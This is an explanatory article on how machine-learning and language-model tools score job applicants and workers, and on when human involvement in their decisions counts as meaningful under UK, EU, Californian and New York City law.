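# Human oversight of machine-learning tools in hiring, discipline and dismissal

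## How a machine-learning tool reaches an employment decision

Many employers now use software to help assess applicants and workers. It may rank applications, mark recorded interviews, compare the output of warehouse workers or flag a driver for a warning. Such software is a decision tool, meaning that it turns data about a person into a score, rank, classification or recommendation that an employer uses in an employment decision. Californian law uses a similar term, "automated decision system". *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a bill on workplace software by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes these systems as typically predictive, with a simplified output that assists or replaces a person's discretion.

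Most of these tools use machine learning, in which a computer derives the sorting rule from examples instead of a person writing it. This makes the tools useful, but it also makes them awkward to oversee, because the employer may be applying a rule that no one on its staff has read.

Usually one organisation, the provider, develops or sells the tool, and another, the deployer, uses it on applicants or workers. The deployer is usually the employer. A large company that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. Broadly, the provider decides how the tool turns data into a score, and the deployer decides what happens to people who score low.

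### From past cases to a score

Suppose a firm wants help choosing among applicants for a supervisor's job. The tool's provider starts with records of the firm's past applicants and employees. Each record contains input features, such as years of experience, certificates, questionnaire answers or the words on a résumé. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the person got the job, stayed for a year or earned a good rating from a manager.

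Training is the search for weights that make the predictions agree as closely as possible with the labels (1 for a past success, 0 for everyone else). In logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, every feature has one weight. The computer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total, z. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1+e^-z), so that a large positive z gives a score near 1 and a large negative z gives a score near 0. The weights are arbitrary at first, and the scores are poor. The computer compares the scores with the labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until further shifts no longer help. In the usual mathematical form, where y is the label and p is the score, it looks for the weights that maximize the sum of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)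 over all past cases. Bigger models have thousands or billions of weights and combine the features in ways that nobody can understand by reading a list of weights, but the principle of training is the same.

To score a new applicant, the model applies its fixed weights to the applicant's features. If the model fits well, a score of 0.43 means that about 43 in 100 past people with similar features had the good label. The score describes that earlier group, which does not include the applicant.

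To turn a score into a decision, the employer needs a pass mark, below which it rejects a candidate or flags a worker. Training the model does not produce a pass mark, so someone has to choose it. The choice may depend more on how many people the recruiters have time to interview than on any judgement about who could do the job. Harver, a hiring platform that the California committee lists among its examples, ranks candidates by predicted fit and lets the employer set the pass mark.

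### What the label stands for

Personnel files do not record merit directly, so someone has to choose a stand-in for it as the label, which is the outcome the tool learns to predict. They often choose a measure because the firm already has it on record.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments in April 2019. Eight built their assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and providers generally let the client choose what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales figures or length of stay. The market has changed a good deal since then, but anyone who trains a model on personnel records still has to make that choice, and it can change who ranks highest. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a data-entry firm that could measure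 its workers by how much data they enter or by how many hours they spend at work. Men and women may work different hours because of differences in home life, so a model that predicts hours can rank women lower even where a model that predicts output would rank them equally with men.

The problem is worse when the label is itself a person's judgement. A model trained on past hiring decisions predicts what the recruiter would decide, so it also learns any prejudice that shaped those decisions. Managers' and customers' ratings carry the same risk. The best-known case is Amazon's. According to the California committee, the company trained a system on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men, and decided in 2015 not to automate its hiring after finding that the system was excluding women from the pool of acceptable candidates.

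Past hiring decisions also affect a tool through the applicants missing from its training data. A firm knows how its employees performed but not how the people it rejected would have done. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), researchers built hiring models from one firm's records. They could observe applicants' potential only where the firm had interviewed them, so they trained the models on interviewed applicants alone. They chose not to count everyone without an interview as a poor prospect, which would have treated the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality. Statistical corrections for this kind of gap exist, but the researchers knew of no commercial hiring tool that used them.

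*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists features as a source of bias, along with training data and ambiguous labels such as tenure, which may reflect historical or structural conditions more than job performance. Deleting the column for sex or disability does little to prevent bias if another column is correlated with it.

A high score therefore means that the person scored resembles the people who got a particular label, and someone who examines the score without knowing the label cannot tell what it is evidence of. None of this shows that the tools do worse than people. Raghavan and colleagues concede that no one can define, let alone collect, an objective measure of a good employee, and providers reply, with some justification, that subjective ratings and skewed histories affect ordinary hiring too.

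### Two applicants, one pass mark

The following model is invented, and much smaller than a real one, but every step in it is the genuine article:

z = −1.5 + 0.4 × years of experience + 1.2 × certificate − 0.3 × years out of work

The certificate counts as 1 for those who hold it and 0 for those who don't. Two people apply, both with three years' experience and no certificate. One has worked without a break, and the other has spent two years out of work. The employer has set the pass mark at 0.40.

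| | z | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 | 0.43 | goes forward |
| Two-year gap | −1.5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.9 | 0.29 | rejected |

Employment gaps have a weight of −0.3 because people with gaps had the good label less often in the old records, not because anyone at the firm wrote a rule against them. If the label was "hired", this pattern may show only that earlier recruiters disliked gaps. The model also has no data on the reason for a gap, and the second applicant may have been ill or looking after a dying parent.

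The rule the firm is actually applying can be found by working backwards from the cutoff score of 0.40, which corresponds to a z of about −0.41. For someone with three years' experience and no certificate, z falls below that once the gap passes 0.35 years, so the firm rejects such people if they have been out of work for more than roughly four months. This policy appears in no handbook, and the firm's managers might well disown it if they saw it written down. The second applicant would have passed with the certificate (0.57), or with about four and a quarter years' experience instead of three.

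With the same weights, a pass mark of 0.25 would have let both applicants through. A full explanation of the rejection must therefore cover both the weight and the pass mark. If the provider fitted the weights and the deployer chose the pass mark, neither can give that explanation alone.

### From informing to acting alone

How much the score matters depends on what the employer has connected it to. Most tools in use have partial autonomy, meaning they settle some outcomes or steps by themselves, within limits people have set, and leave the rest to a person. Tools can be placed on a four-point scale by asking what happens to the applicant or worker if no person does anything.

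| The tool | If nobody does anything | Example |
|---|---|---|
| informs | nothing changes | a dashboard of output per worker |
| recommends | nothing changes until a person acts on the suggestion | a résumé scorer that proposes a shortlist |
| acts unless stopped | the outcome takes effect when the time runs out | a rejection message that goes out on Friday unless a recruiter cancels it |
| acts alone | the outcome has already taken effect | software that locks a courier's account |

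The same product can recommend or act alone, depending on how the employer sets it up. A résumé scorer that only ranks applications is recommending. If the employer adds a pass mark and an automatic rejection message, the scorer acts alone on everyone below the mark and recommends everyone above it. Even ranking alone can have a similar effect. If 800 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the applicant ranked 400th has lost the job without anyone having decided against them.

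Chatbot interviews also range across the scale. A chatbot informs the recruiter if it asks about shift availability and passes on the answers. It makes a recommendation if it scores the answers, and it acts alone if it ends the conversation when a candidate gives the wrong reply.

Productivity monitoring tools usually start by giving managers information. The California committee describes WorkTime, which tracks office workers' computer activity and ranks them by productivity and distraction, and Centrical, which ranks workers by task completion, accuracy and sales. The stakes rise when a tool's output feeds into another decision, such as pay. In one case the committee cites, a company put cameras with automated analysis in its delivery vans, and drivers lost bonuses because the system penalised them when other cars cut them off. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports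 a lawsuit in which current and former Meta staff allege that the company used keystroke and activity monitoring, dashboards of each person's AI use, and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to select people for a mass layoff. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are true, tools that each appeared only to provide information together produced the list of people to lay off.

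Account suspension is at the most automated end of the range when the software carries it out. For someone who finds work through an app, losing access to the account, which platforms call deactivation, has much the same effect as suspension or dismissal, and the California committee's analysis groups it with both. If a fraud or identity score locks the account automatically, the worker stops earning immediately, and any human review comes afterwards.

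A tool can be more automated at some steps of a decision than at others. It may collect and analyse the data alone, recommend a choice, and leave the final act to a manager, who then sees only what the earlier steps passed on. A low level of automation also does not prove that a person is deciding. People tend to follow a machine's output even when other information in front of them should have led them to a different conclusion, a tendency known as automation bias. Whether the law treats a tool as supporting a decision or making it depends partly on what the people using it do in practice.

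### When a language model gives the score

Some newer screeners use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, instead of a model trained on the employer's past cases. The provider or employer gives it a job description, a résumé and a written instruction to assess the candidate. The model has no table of features with weights, such as −0.3, that an auditor could find and question. It also has no hiring label, since its weights come mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Any association it has with a two-year employment gap is somewhere in those weights, and the practical way to find it is to give the model pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap and compare the results.

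In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a résumé that had exactly the required qualifications, then removed required ones or added preferred ones. Four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) judged every résumé 20 times. The researchers also varied the form of the answer: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, or a ranking of four.

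When three qualifications on a résumé changed, the 0–100 score reflected the change most reliably and the shortlist-or-reject answer least reliably. For a backend software job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but the same model shortlisted every version every time when asked only to shortlist or reject. An employer using the shortlist-or-reject format would not have learnt that anything was missing. The checklist was reliable for added qualifications, but the share of missing required qualifications that the models noticed ranged from 26% to 87%.

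The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore corresponds to shortlisting by the first two models and rejection by the other two. If a provider replaces the model underneath its product, the hiring rule can change even though the employer keeps the same pass mark.

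Order also mattered. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between surname group and score, but they did find one weakened résumé that GPT-OSS-120B scored at 55 under one surname and 78 under another, on either side of that model's own threshold of 73. They searched for such pairs after the fact, so this one doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

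*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also found that presentation affects screening decisions. When researchers changed how a résumé presented a candidate's competence without changing the competence itself, Llama-3.1-chat reversed 29.6% of its decisions and Mistral reversed 41.4%. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these rates may be higher or lower than those of the tools employers use today. I would not apply them to a current product without testing it.

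*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested the effect of rewording the instruction to the model while leaving the résumés unchanged. With a human rewording, one of its two measures of validity fell by 0.06 on average and the other rose by 0.07; a machine rewording made little difference. Even when an average over many comparisons holds steady, individual candidates can change places, which can change who is rejected. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), on automated job interviews, cites a preprint in which models differed in how consistently they marked the same material twice and in how far they agreed with one another. It also warns against treating every difference in expression as noise, since clear communication may be part of the job.

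The form of a tool's answer also affects its autonomy. Roy and colleagues treat a model that answers "shortlist" or "reject" as making the whole screening judgement, and one that produces a checklist as leaving the final decision to a person. They sensibly add that the surrounding workflow can change who decides in either case. For example, a recruiter may have to approve each shortlist-or-reject answer, or an automatic rule may turn the checklist into a decision.

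An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching for candidates, reading their résumés, writing to them, holding a first interview and booking the second. Each step uses the previous step's output, so mistakes accumulate. In a hypothetical case, an agent runs four screening steps, and each keeps 90% of the suitable people who reach it. If the errors are independent, about 66 of every 100 suitable people pass all four steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656). The manager who interviews the finalists, however carefully, may have no sign that the other 34 existed.

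### How common the tools are

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that fully or partly automates tasks managers used to do. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

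Those headline figures are easy to misuse because they exclude hiring, include software with no AI in it, and count a firm as a user even if it only has a program that allocates shifts. Tools that evaluate workers are much less common outside the United States, used by 35% of firms in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool for sanctioning poor performance, and 23% had one for rewarding good performance.

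SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisation's HR function used AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Adoption in HR was 60% among the largest organisations and 33% among small ones. Since big employers also tend to attract more applications, a job-seeker probably encounters these tools in more than 27% of applications. According to SHRM, the most common recruiting uses are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews. Of these, only the screening involves a judgement about a person. Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, also found modest use among New Jersey employers, with use consistently higher for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones.

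Polls by companies that serve job-seekers give far higher figures than SHRM's. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees. These companies can benefit from applicants' anxiety, and they ask different questions of different people, so SHRM's lower figure deserves more weight.

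It is harder to establish how often the software rejects people without human review. In a 2026 Resume Genius poll, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% of hiring managers said AI screened out some candidates under rules that people had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In another poll, reported by HR Dive, 35% of the companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage of hiring, and a further 39% did so only in the early stages. A person might have considered such a recommendation carefully or accepted it with a single click, and the respondents may not know which.

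### Oversight and accountability

The reviewer is the person the employer assigns to examine a tool's output in an individual case. Human oversight is broader and covers the means by which people monitor a tool, examine its outputs, and can change or stop them. A recruiter who reads a rejected application is exercising oversight, and so is a manager who switches the tool off after noticing that rejections have doubled since last month.

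Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. The political scientist Mark Bovens described it as a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, another can judge the explanation, and consequences may follow. In employment, an identifiable party must answer for the decision to someone who can do something about it. The tool cannot be that party, because it has no conduct to justify and no stake in the consequences.

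Oversight and accountability do not always occur together. Recruiters may be free to change any score without anyone having to explain a rejection, or a director may have to answer to a tribunal for a tool that no one on the staff had the power to stop. Among managers in the OECD's survey who used algorithmic management, 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong. This was the most common concern, just ahead of being unable to follow the tool's logic. Yet nearly 90% said their firms had at least one governance measure, most often guidelines.

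Guidelines alone would change nothing for the hypothetical applicant with the two-year gap. Oversight would mean that a reviewer sees the application before the rejection goes out, can ask about the gap, and can advance the applicant despite the score of 0.29. Accountability would mean that a named person at the firm has to explain to someone entitled to reject the explanation why the pass mark is 0.40 and why time out of work counts against any applicant.

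## Establishing whether the tool or a person decides

An employer that wants people to oversee its software first has to find out which outcomes people already decide. It lists every point at which someone can move forward or drop out, then checks whether a human considered each person's case at that point before the outcome took effect. The decision had meaningful human involvement if the human considered the individual case and had real power to change the outcome in time. Otherwise it was solely automated, even if somebody clicked to confirm it.

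In the European Union, the United Kingdom, California and New York City, an employer's legal duties depend partly on how much of the decision it left to the software. The employer usually assesses this itself and has an interest in the result.

### Finding the points where people drop out

It is safer to start with the applicants than with a list of the software the employer has bought. The employer takes a vacancy that has closed, counts everyone who applied, and works out where each of them left the process. If the groups don't add up to the total, the employer has missed a point where people leave. Most employers would start with the software list, which is useful but incomplete, because the same résumé scorer can recommend in one department and reject in another, and because some people drop out between two products.

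A hiring process can eliminate applicants in ways that don't look like decisions. A chatbot may end the conversation after a wrong answer, or an online form may not let the applicant continue to the next page. An application can also sit in a queue until the vacancy closes. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a compliance-software company, gives the example of a tool that hides low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

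For each person removed from the process, the employer needs to know what caused the removal (a score, a fixed rule, a time limit or somebody's judgement), when it took effect, and what any human had looked at by then. The written procedure is a poor guide to what people looked at, since it may require recruiters to read every application when the system's logs show that they opened one in ten.

The same exercise works for existing workers, for whom the outcomes include a warning, a lost bonus, a cut in shifts and a locked account. The employer should also look for people whom a tool never put forward, such as workers missing from a list of candidates for promotion, since they have no rejection to complain about.

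### A funnel with 1,000 applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises a job and gets 1,000 applications. Its decision tool scores each applicant, automatically emails a rejection to the 400 who fall below the pass mark, and ranks the other 600. A recruiter reads the answers and résumé in each of the top 60 applications and chooses whom to interview. She then rejects the remaining 540 applicants with one click.

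| Group | Number | What a person looked at before the outcome | Cases a person considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the pass mark | 400 | nothing | 0 |
| Ranked 61st to 600th | 540 | a list in rank order | 0 |
| Ranked 1st to 60th | 60 | answers, résumé and score | 60 |

A person considered 60 cases, and the other 940 applicants lost the job without any individual consideration.

If the employer's system logs who issued each outcome, its records will show that the software rejected 400 people and the recruiter dealt with 600. The employer could then sincerely say that a human made 60% of the decisions, even though a person considered only 6% of the cases.

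The recruiter's final click doesn't show that a person decided, because all she knew about the 540 people was that the tool had ranked them below 60th. If the tool had mistakenly swapped the scores of the applicants who should have been 40th and 312th, the stronger applicant would have been among the 540 rejected, and nothing the recruiter did would have caught the error. She had the power to open that application and advance the person, but she didn't use it and had no information that would have prompted her to.

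People had earlier set the pass mark and decided to read only 60 applications, and someone should answer for those decisions. The employer might argue that these were the important choices, but they were choices about a procedure, made by people who knew nothing about the applicant in 312th place.

A better reply is that recruiters left applications unread long before they had software to rank them. A recruiter with 1,000 letters might have read the first 60 to arrive and thrown the rest away, so the other 940 applicants got no consideration either. But unlike arrival order, the software's ranking is an assessment of each person's suitability, and it determines who goes unread. If that assessment is consistently wrong about some sort of person, such as the applicant who lost the job because of a two-year gap, that sort of person goes unread every time, possibly at every employer that uses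 the tool.

A person would need 47 hours to consider all 940 applications at three minutes each. An employer may decide that this is too long for one vacancy, and in some places the law allows that choice. But an employer that makes it can't also claim that a person considered every applicant.

### What the British regulator found

The best evidence on how employers describe such processes comes from *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The report draws on what over 30 employers told the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions.

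According to the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report, most of the employers regarded their tools as "decision support". They said they required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

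In one of the chapter's cases, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, despite the manager's training and access to the answers.

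A single process can therefore contain some decisions made by a person and others made by the tool. A manager may have weighed up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejected another candidate for the same job on a colour rating alone. Asking whether the process involves a human doesn't establish how each candidate was decided on. The ICO wants human involvement to extend to every candidate within a stage, including those who score badly, who have the most to lose from a wrong score.

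The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and the report gives no figure for how many of the 30 or so were making solely automated decisions. Volunteers may be more confident of their practices than other employers, so practice in general could be worse, but the ICO also saw only what the volunteers chose to show it. The finding is evidence that employers can easily misdescribe their own processes, but it cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

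The ICO lets employers either change their processes so that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires, including ways to contest the outcome. In a news release issued with the report, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO said that automation can help employers handle large numbers of applications consistently and quickly. The ICO allows automated rejections, but it objects when employers withhold the safeguards because they believe a manager made the decision.

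### Fit scores and yes/no questions

Some automatic rejections fall outside these rules. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes two cases. In one, a tool uses a personality test, a game, a written interview or the application itself to calculate how well each candidate fits the job. It rejects everyone below a pass mark by email and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers and manually reject the others without considering every application. This closely matches the invented funnel, and the ICO classes both the emailed and the manual rejections as automated decisions. The choice among candidates interviewed face to face is not solely automated.

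In the other case, the employer asks whether the candidate meets an essential requirement, such as permission to work in the UK or membership of a professional body. The tool rejects anyone who answers no. No human looks at the application here either, but the ICO says this is not automated decision-making, because the tool only carries out what a person decided in advance for each answer.

The distinction depends on what the regulator means by a decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision beforehand, and the till applies it. A lettings platform evaluates a person when it uses their rental history and behaviour to decide whether they may rent an expensive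 property. A person also fixes a pass mark of 0.40 in advance, but the tool has to evaluate the applicant before anyone can apply it.

Some tools will be hard to classify. For example, a language model might read each résumé and report whether the candidate has the required certificate. Its answer is a yes or a no, like the answer on a form, but the model infers it from the text and can be wrong. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, models overlooked missing qualifications. In the ICO's example, the candidate answers the question. The guidance doesn't discuss a model that infers the answer, but on the ICO's reasoning such a model seems more like the lettings platform than the till.

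A yes/no rule can fall outside the definition and still be a bad rule. An employer could ask applicants whether they had been out of work for more than four months and reject everyone who said yes. That would have much the same effect as the hidden rule in the scoring model, and discrimination law might still apply, but everyone could see the rule and ask who had chosen it. The employer's list of exits should include such questions, with a note that a person chose the rule and nobody considered the individual.

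### The European test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review, so Article 22 would still cover the rejections of the 540 applicants despite the click.

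The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they don't object. A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

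The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave lenders a score for the probability that a customer would repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that treating only the lender's final step as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did, would have no duty to explain it.

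The reasoning carries over to hiring fairly easily. A provider that sells fit scores is much like SCHUFA, particularly if it calculates them for its own purposes and supplies them to many employers. If the provider only processes data on the employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for the score. In either case, the ruling undermines the argument that the tool only scored the applicants and the recruiter rejected them.

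The SCHUFA judgment may even affect the 60 applicants whose cases the recruiter read. Under the British approach, there is no difficulty because she considered each of them. But if she then interviewed the top ten in exactly the tool's order, as she does for every vacancy, a court might say that she had drawn strongly on the score. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it did not involve a reviewer who had studied the case herself, so the question remains open for employers in the EU.

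The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but no amendment had become law by late October 2026. The proposal would have recast the article as a list of the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let such a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have helped employers considerably, because a human can nearly always make a hiring decision.

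The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that an early Council text seemed to remove them. A June note from the Council's presidency, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR changes then under discussion, and none of them concerns that article. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Until those talks finish, employers have to work with the existing article. The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight are separate from it.

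### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An employer may now take significant decisions this way if it provides the required safeguards. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

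In its draft guidance, the ICO explains what it thinks meaningful involvement requires in each decision about a person. The reviewer should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

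That last condition rules out two common arrangements. Spot checks are a good way to find faults in a tool, but if a recruiter checks 50 of the 940 rejections, no human is involved in the other 890. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because the designers finish their work long before the tool assesses a particular applicant.

It matters just as much that the person steps in before the employer applies the decision, while it can still change. If software locks a courier's account on Monday and a manager looks at the case on Thursday, the suspension was automated, however careful the manager is. The manager's review is still worth having, but it belongs with the arrangements for contesting a decision.

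Two of the ICO's examples apply the test to employees. In one, a clocking-in system reports that someone has been late a set number of times, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement. In the other, a factory system predicts each worker's productivity and sets their pay for every shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. That is a solely automated decision with a significant effect. The lateness example depends on what the manager does. If she approved a batch of 80 such reports on a Friday afternoon, she would be in the same position as the recruiter with her 540 applicants.

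The ICO's contents page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presented this guidance as a draft in June 2026, so employers should look for a final version before relying on its wording. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft on 31 March, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that it closed on 29 May, with a final version due that summer. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Article 22A is already law, and the ICO says that its guidance treated rubber-stamping as no human involvement even under the old article.

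### The tests in California and New York City

California's privacy regulations define the human's role more precisely than either European text. Section 7001(e) covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

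All three conditions have to hold. The recruiter in the funnel may know what a score means and have full authority over who gets an interview, but she analysed nothing about the 540, so the regulations treat the tool as having replaced her. A manager who studies each score closely and looks at nothing else would probably not meet all three either. The ICO stresses timing, but the definition doesn't mention it. According to Rijo, the regulator adopted these rules in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. A separate Californian law deals with dismissal and discipline.

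New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools based on how much weight the employer gives their output. It does not address a reviewer's training or authority. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including one reached by a person. An employer with such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

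| Rule | What takes a decision outside it | What the employer must do if the decision is inside |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | a human role that is more than token, and (after SCHUFA) no strong reliance on an automated score | show that contract, law or explicit consent allows it, and provide safeguards |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | meaningful human involvement in taking the decision | provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
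| California, section 7001(e) | a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | give notice and information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | a score that is neither the only factor nor the heaviest and overrules nothing | commission and publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates |

All four rules would cover the one-click rejection of the 540 if the employer and the job come under the law in question. They can differ on the 60 whose applications the recruiter read. If she gave the score less weight than the résumé, her decisions fall outside all four. If she read everything but gave the score the most weight, New York's definition still applies, Article 22 may apply because of SCHUFA, and the British and Californian tests probably don't. A multinational employer therefore can't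 rely on a legal opinion from one country in another, but it can use the same list of exits everywhere because every test depends on who looked at what, and when.

### The advantage of claiming that a person decides

Under each of these rules, an employer can benefit from saying that a human is involved. The benefit is largest under the GDPR, where a solely automated decision may be unlawful. It is smaller in the UK, where the employer can automate openly if it provides the safeguards. In New York, an employer that claims the score is only one of several factors, and not the one given the most weight, avoids an audit that it would have to publish. An employer that really does put a person in charge deserves to be exempt from these duties, but from outside, its process looks the same as one where the person just clicks through a list.

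Official statistics have the same problem. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the true rate is low because people remain involved. Its recruitment report gives good reason to doubt this, at least for hiring, because it found employers using such labels for tools that were making decisions, so the 1% figure may largely reflect what firms call their software.

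Surveys that ask about human oversight in different ways get different answers. In one that the assessment cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and only 2% reported no oversight. The recruitment report cites a poll of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a background-checking company. In that poll, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The polls cover different groups, and Zinc sells services to recruiters, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. A firm could also give both answers truthfully if it checks the candidates it likes and lets the software reject the rest.

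Employers may disclose little when they alone decide whether a law applies to them, as they do under New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires, much as a job-seeker might. The students checked 391 employers and found published bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

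The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have used one but judged that it did not substantially assist or replace anyone's discretion. Employers do not have to publish that judgement or their reasons for it, so an investigator who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law does not apply to the employer or the employer is ignoring it.

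Enforcement did little to resolve it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Rejected applicants who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain about it. The auditors' 17 cases were not proven breaches, but the gap suggests that the department was not looking very hard.

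An obvious remedy is to widen the definition so that claiming a human role no longer exempts a tool. California tried this in a November 2024 draft of its regulations, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing an output that was a key factor in it. That wording would have covered most résumé scorers, even if a recruiter read every application.

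Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the draft would cover ordinary software and attach costly notices and opt-outs to decisions that people were making. Governor Gavin Newsom also warned the regulator about costs and unintended consequences. A narrower definition would also give employers some reason to involve a person properly. If an employer has the same duties whether its recruiter reads 1,000 applications or clicks once, the law gives it no reason to pay for the 47 hours of reading.

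The California Privacy Protection Agency largely accepted the case for narrowing the rules. In May 2025 it removed the wording about facilitating decisions and limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also added the three conditions for human involvement, so a business can't avoid the rules just by having somebody sign off the output. Labour and privacy groups complained that the narrower text would let employers exempt themselves. Evidence from New York gives the complaint some support, although California's conditions specify what the human must do in much more detail than the city's rule on the weight of a score.

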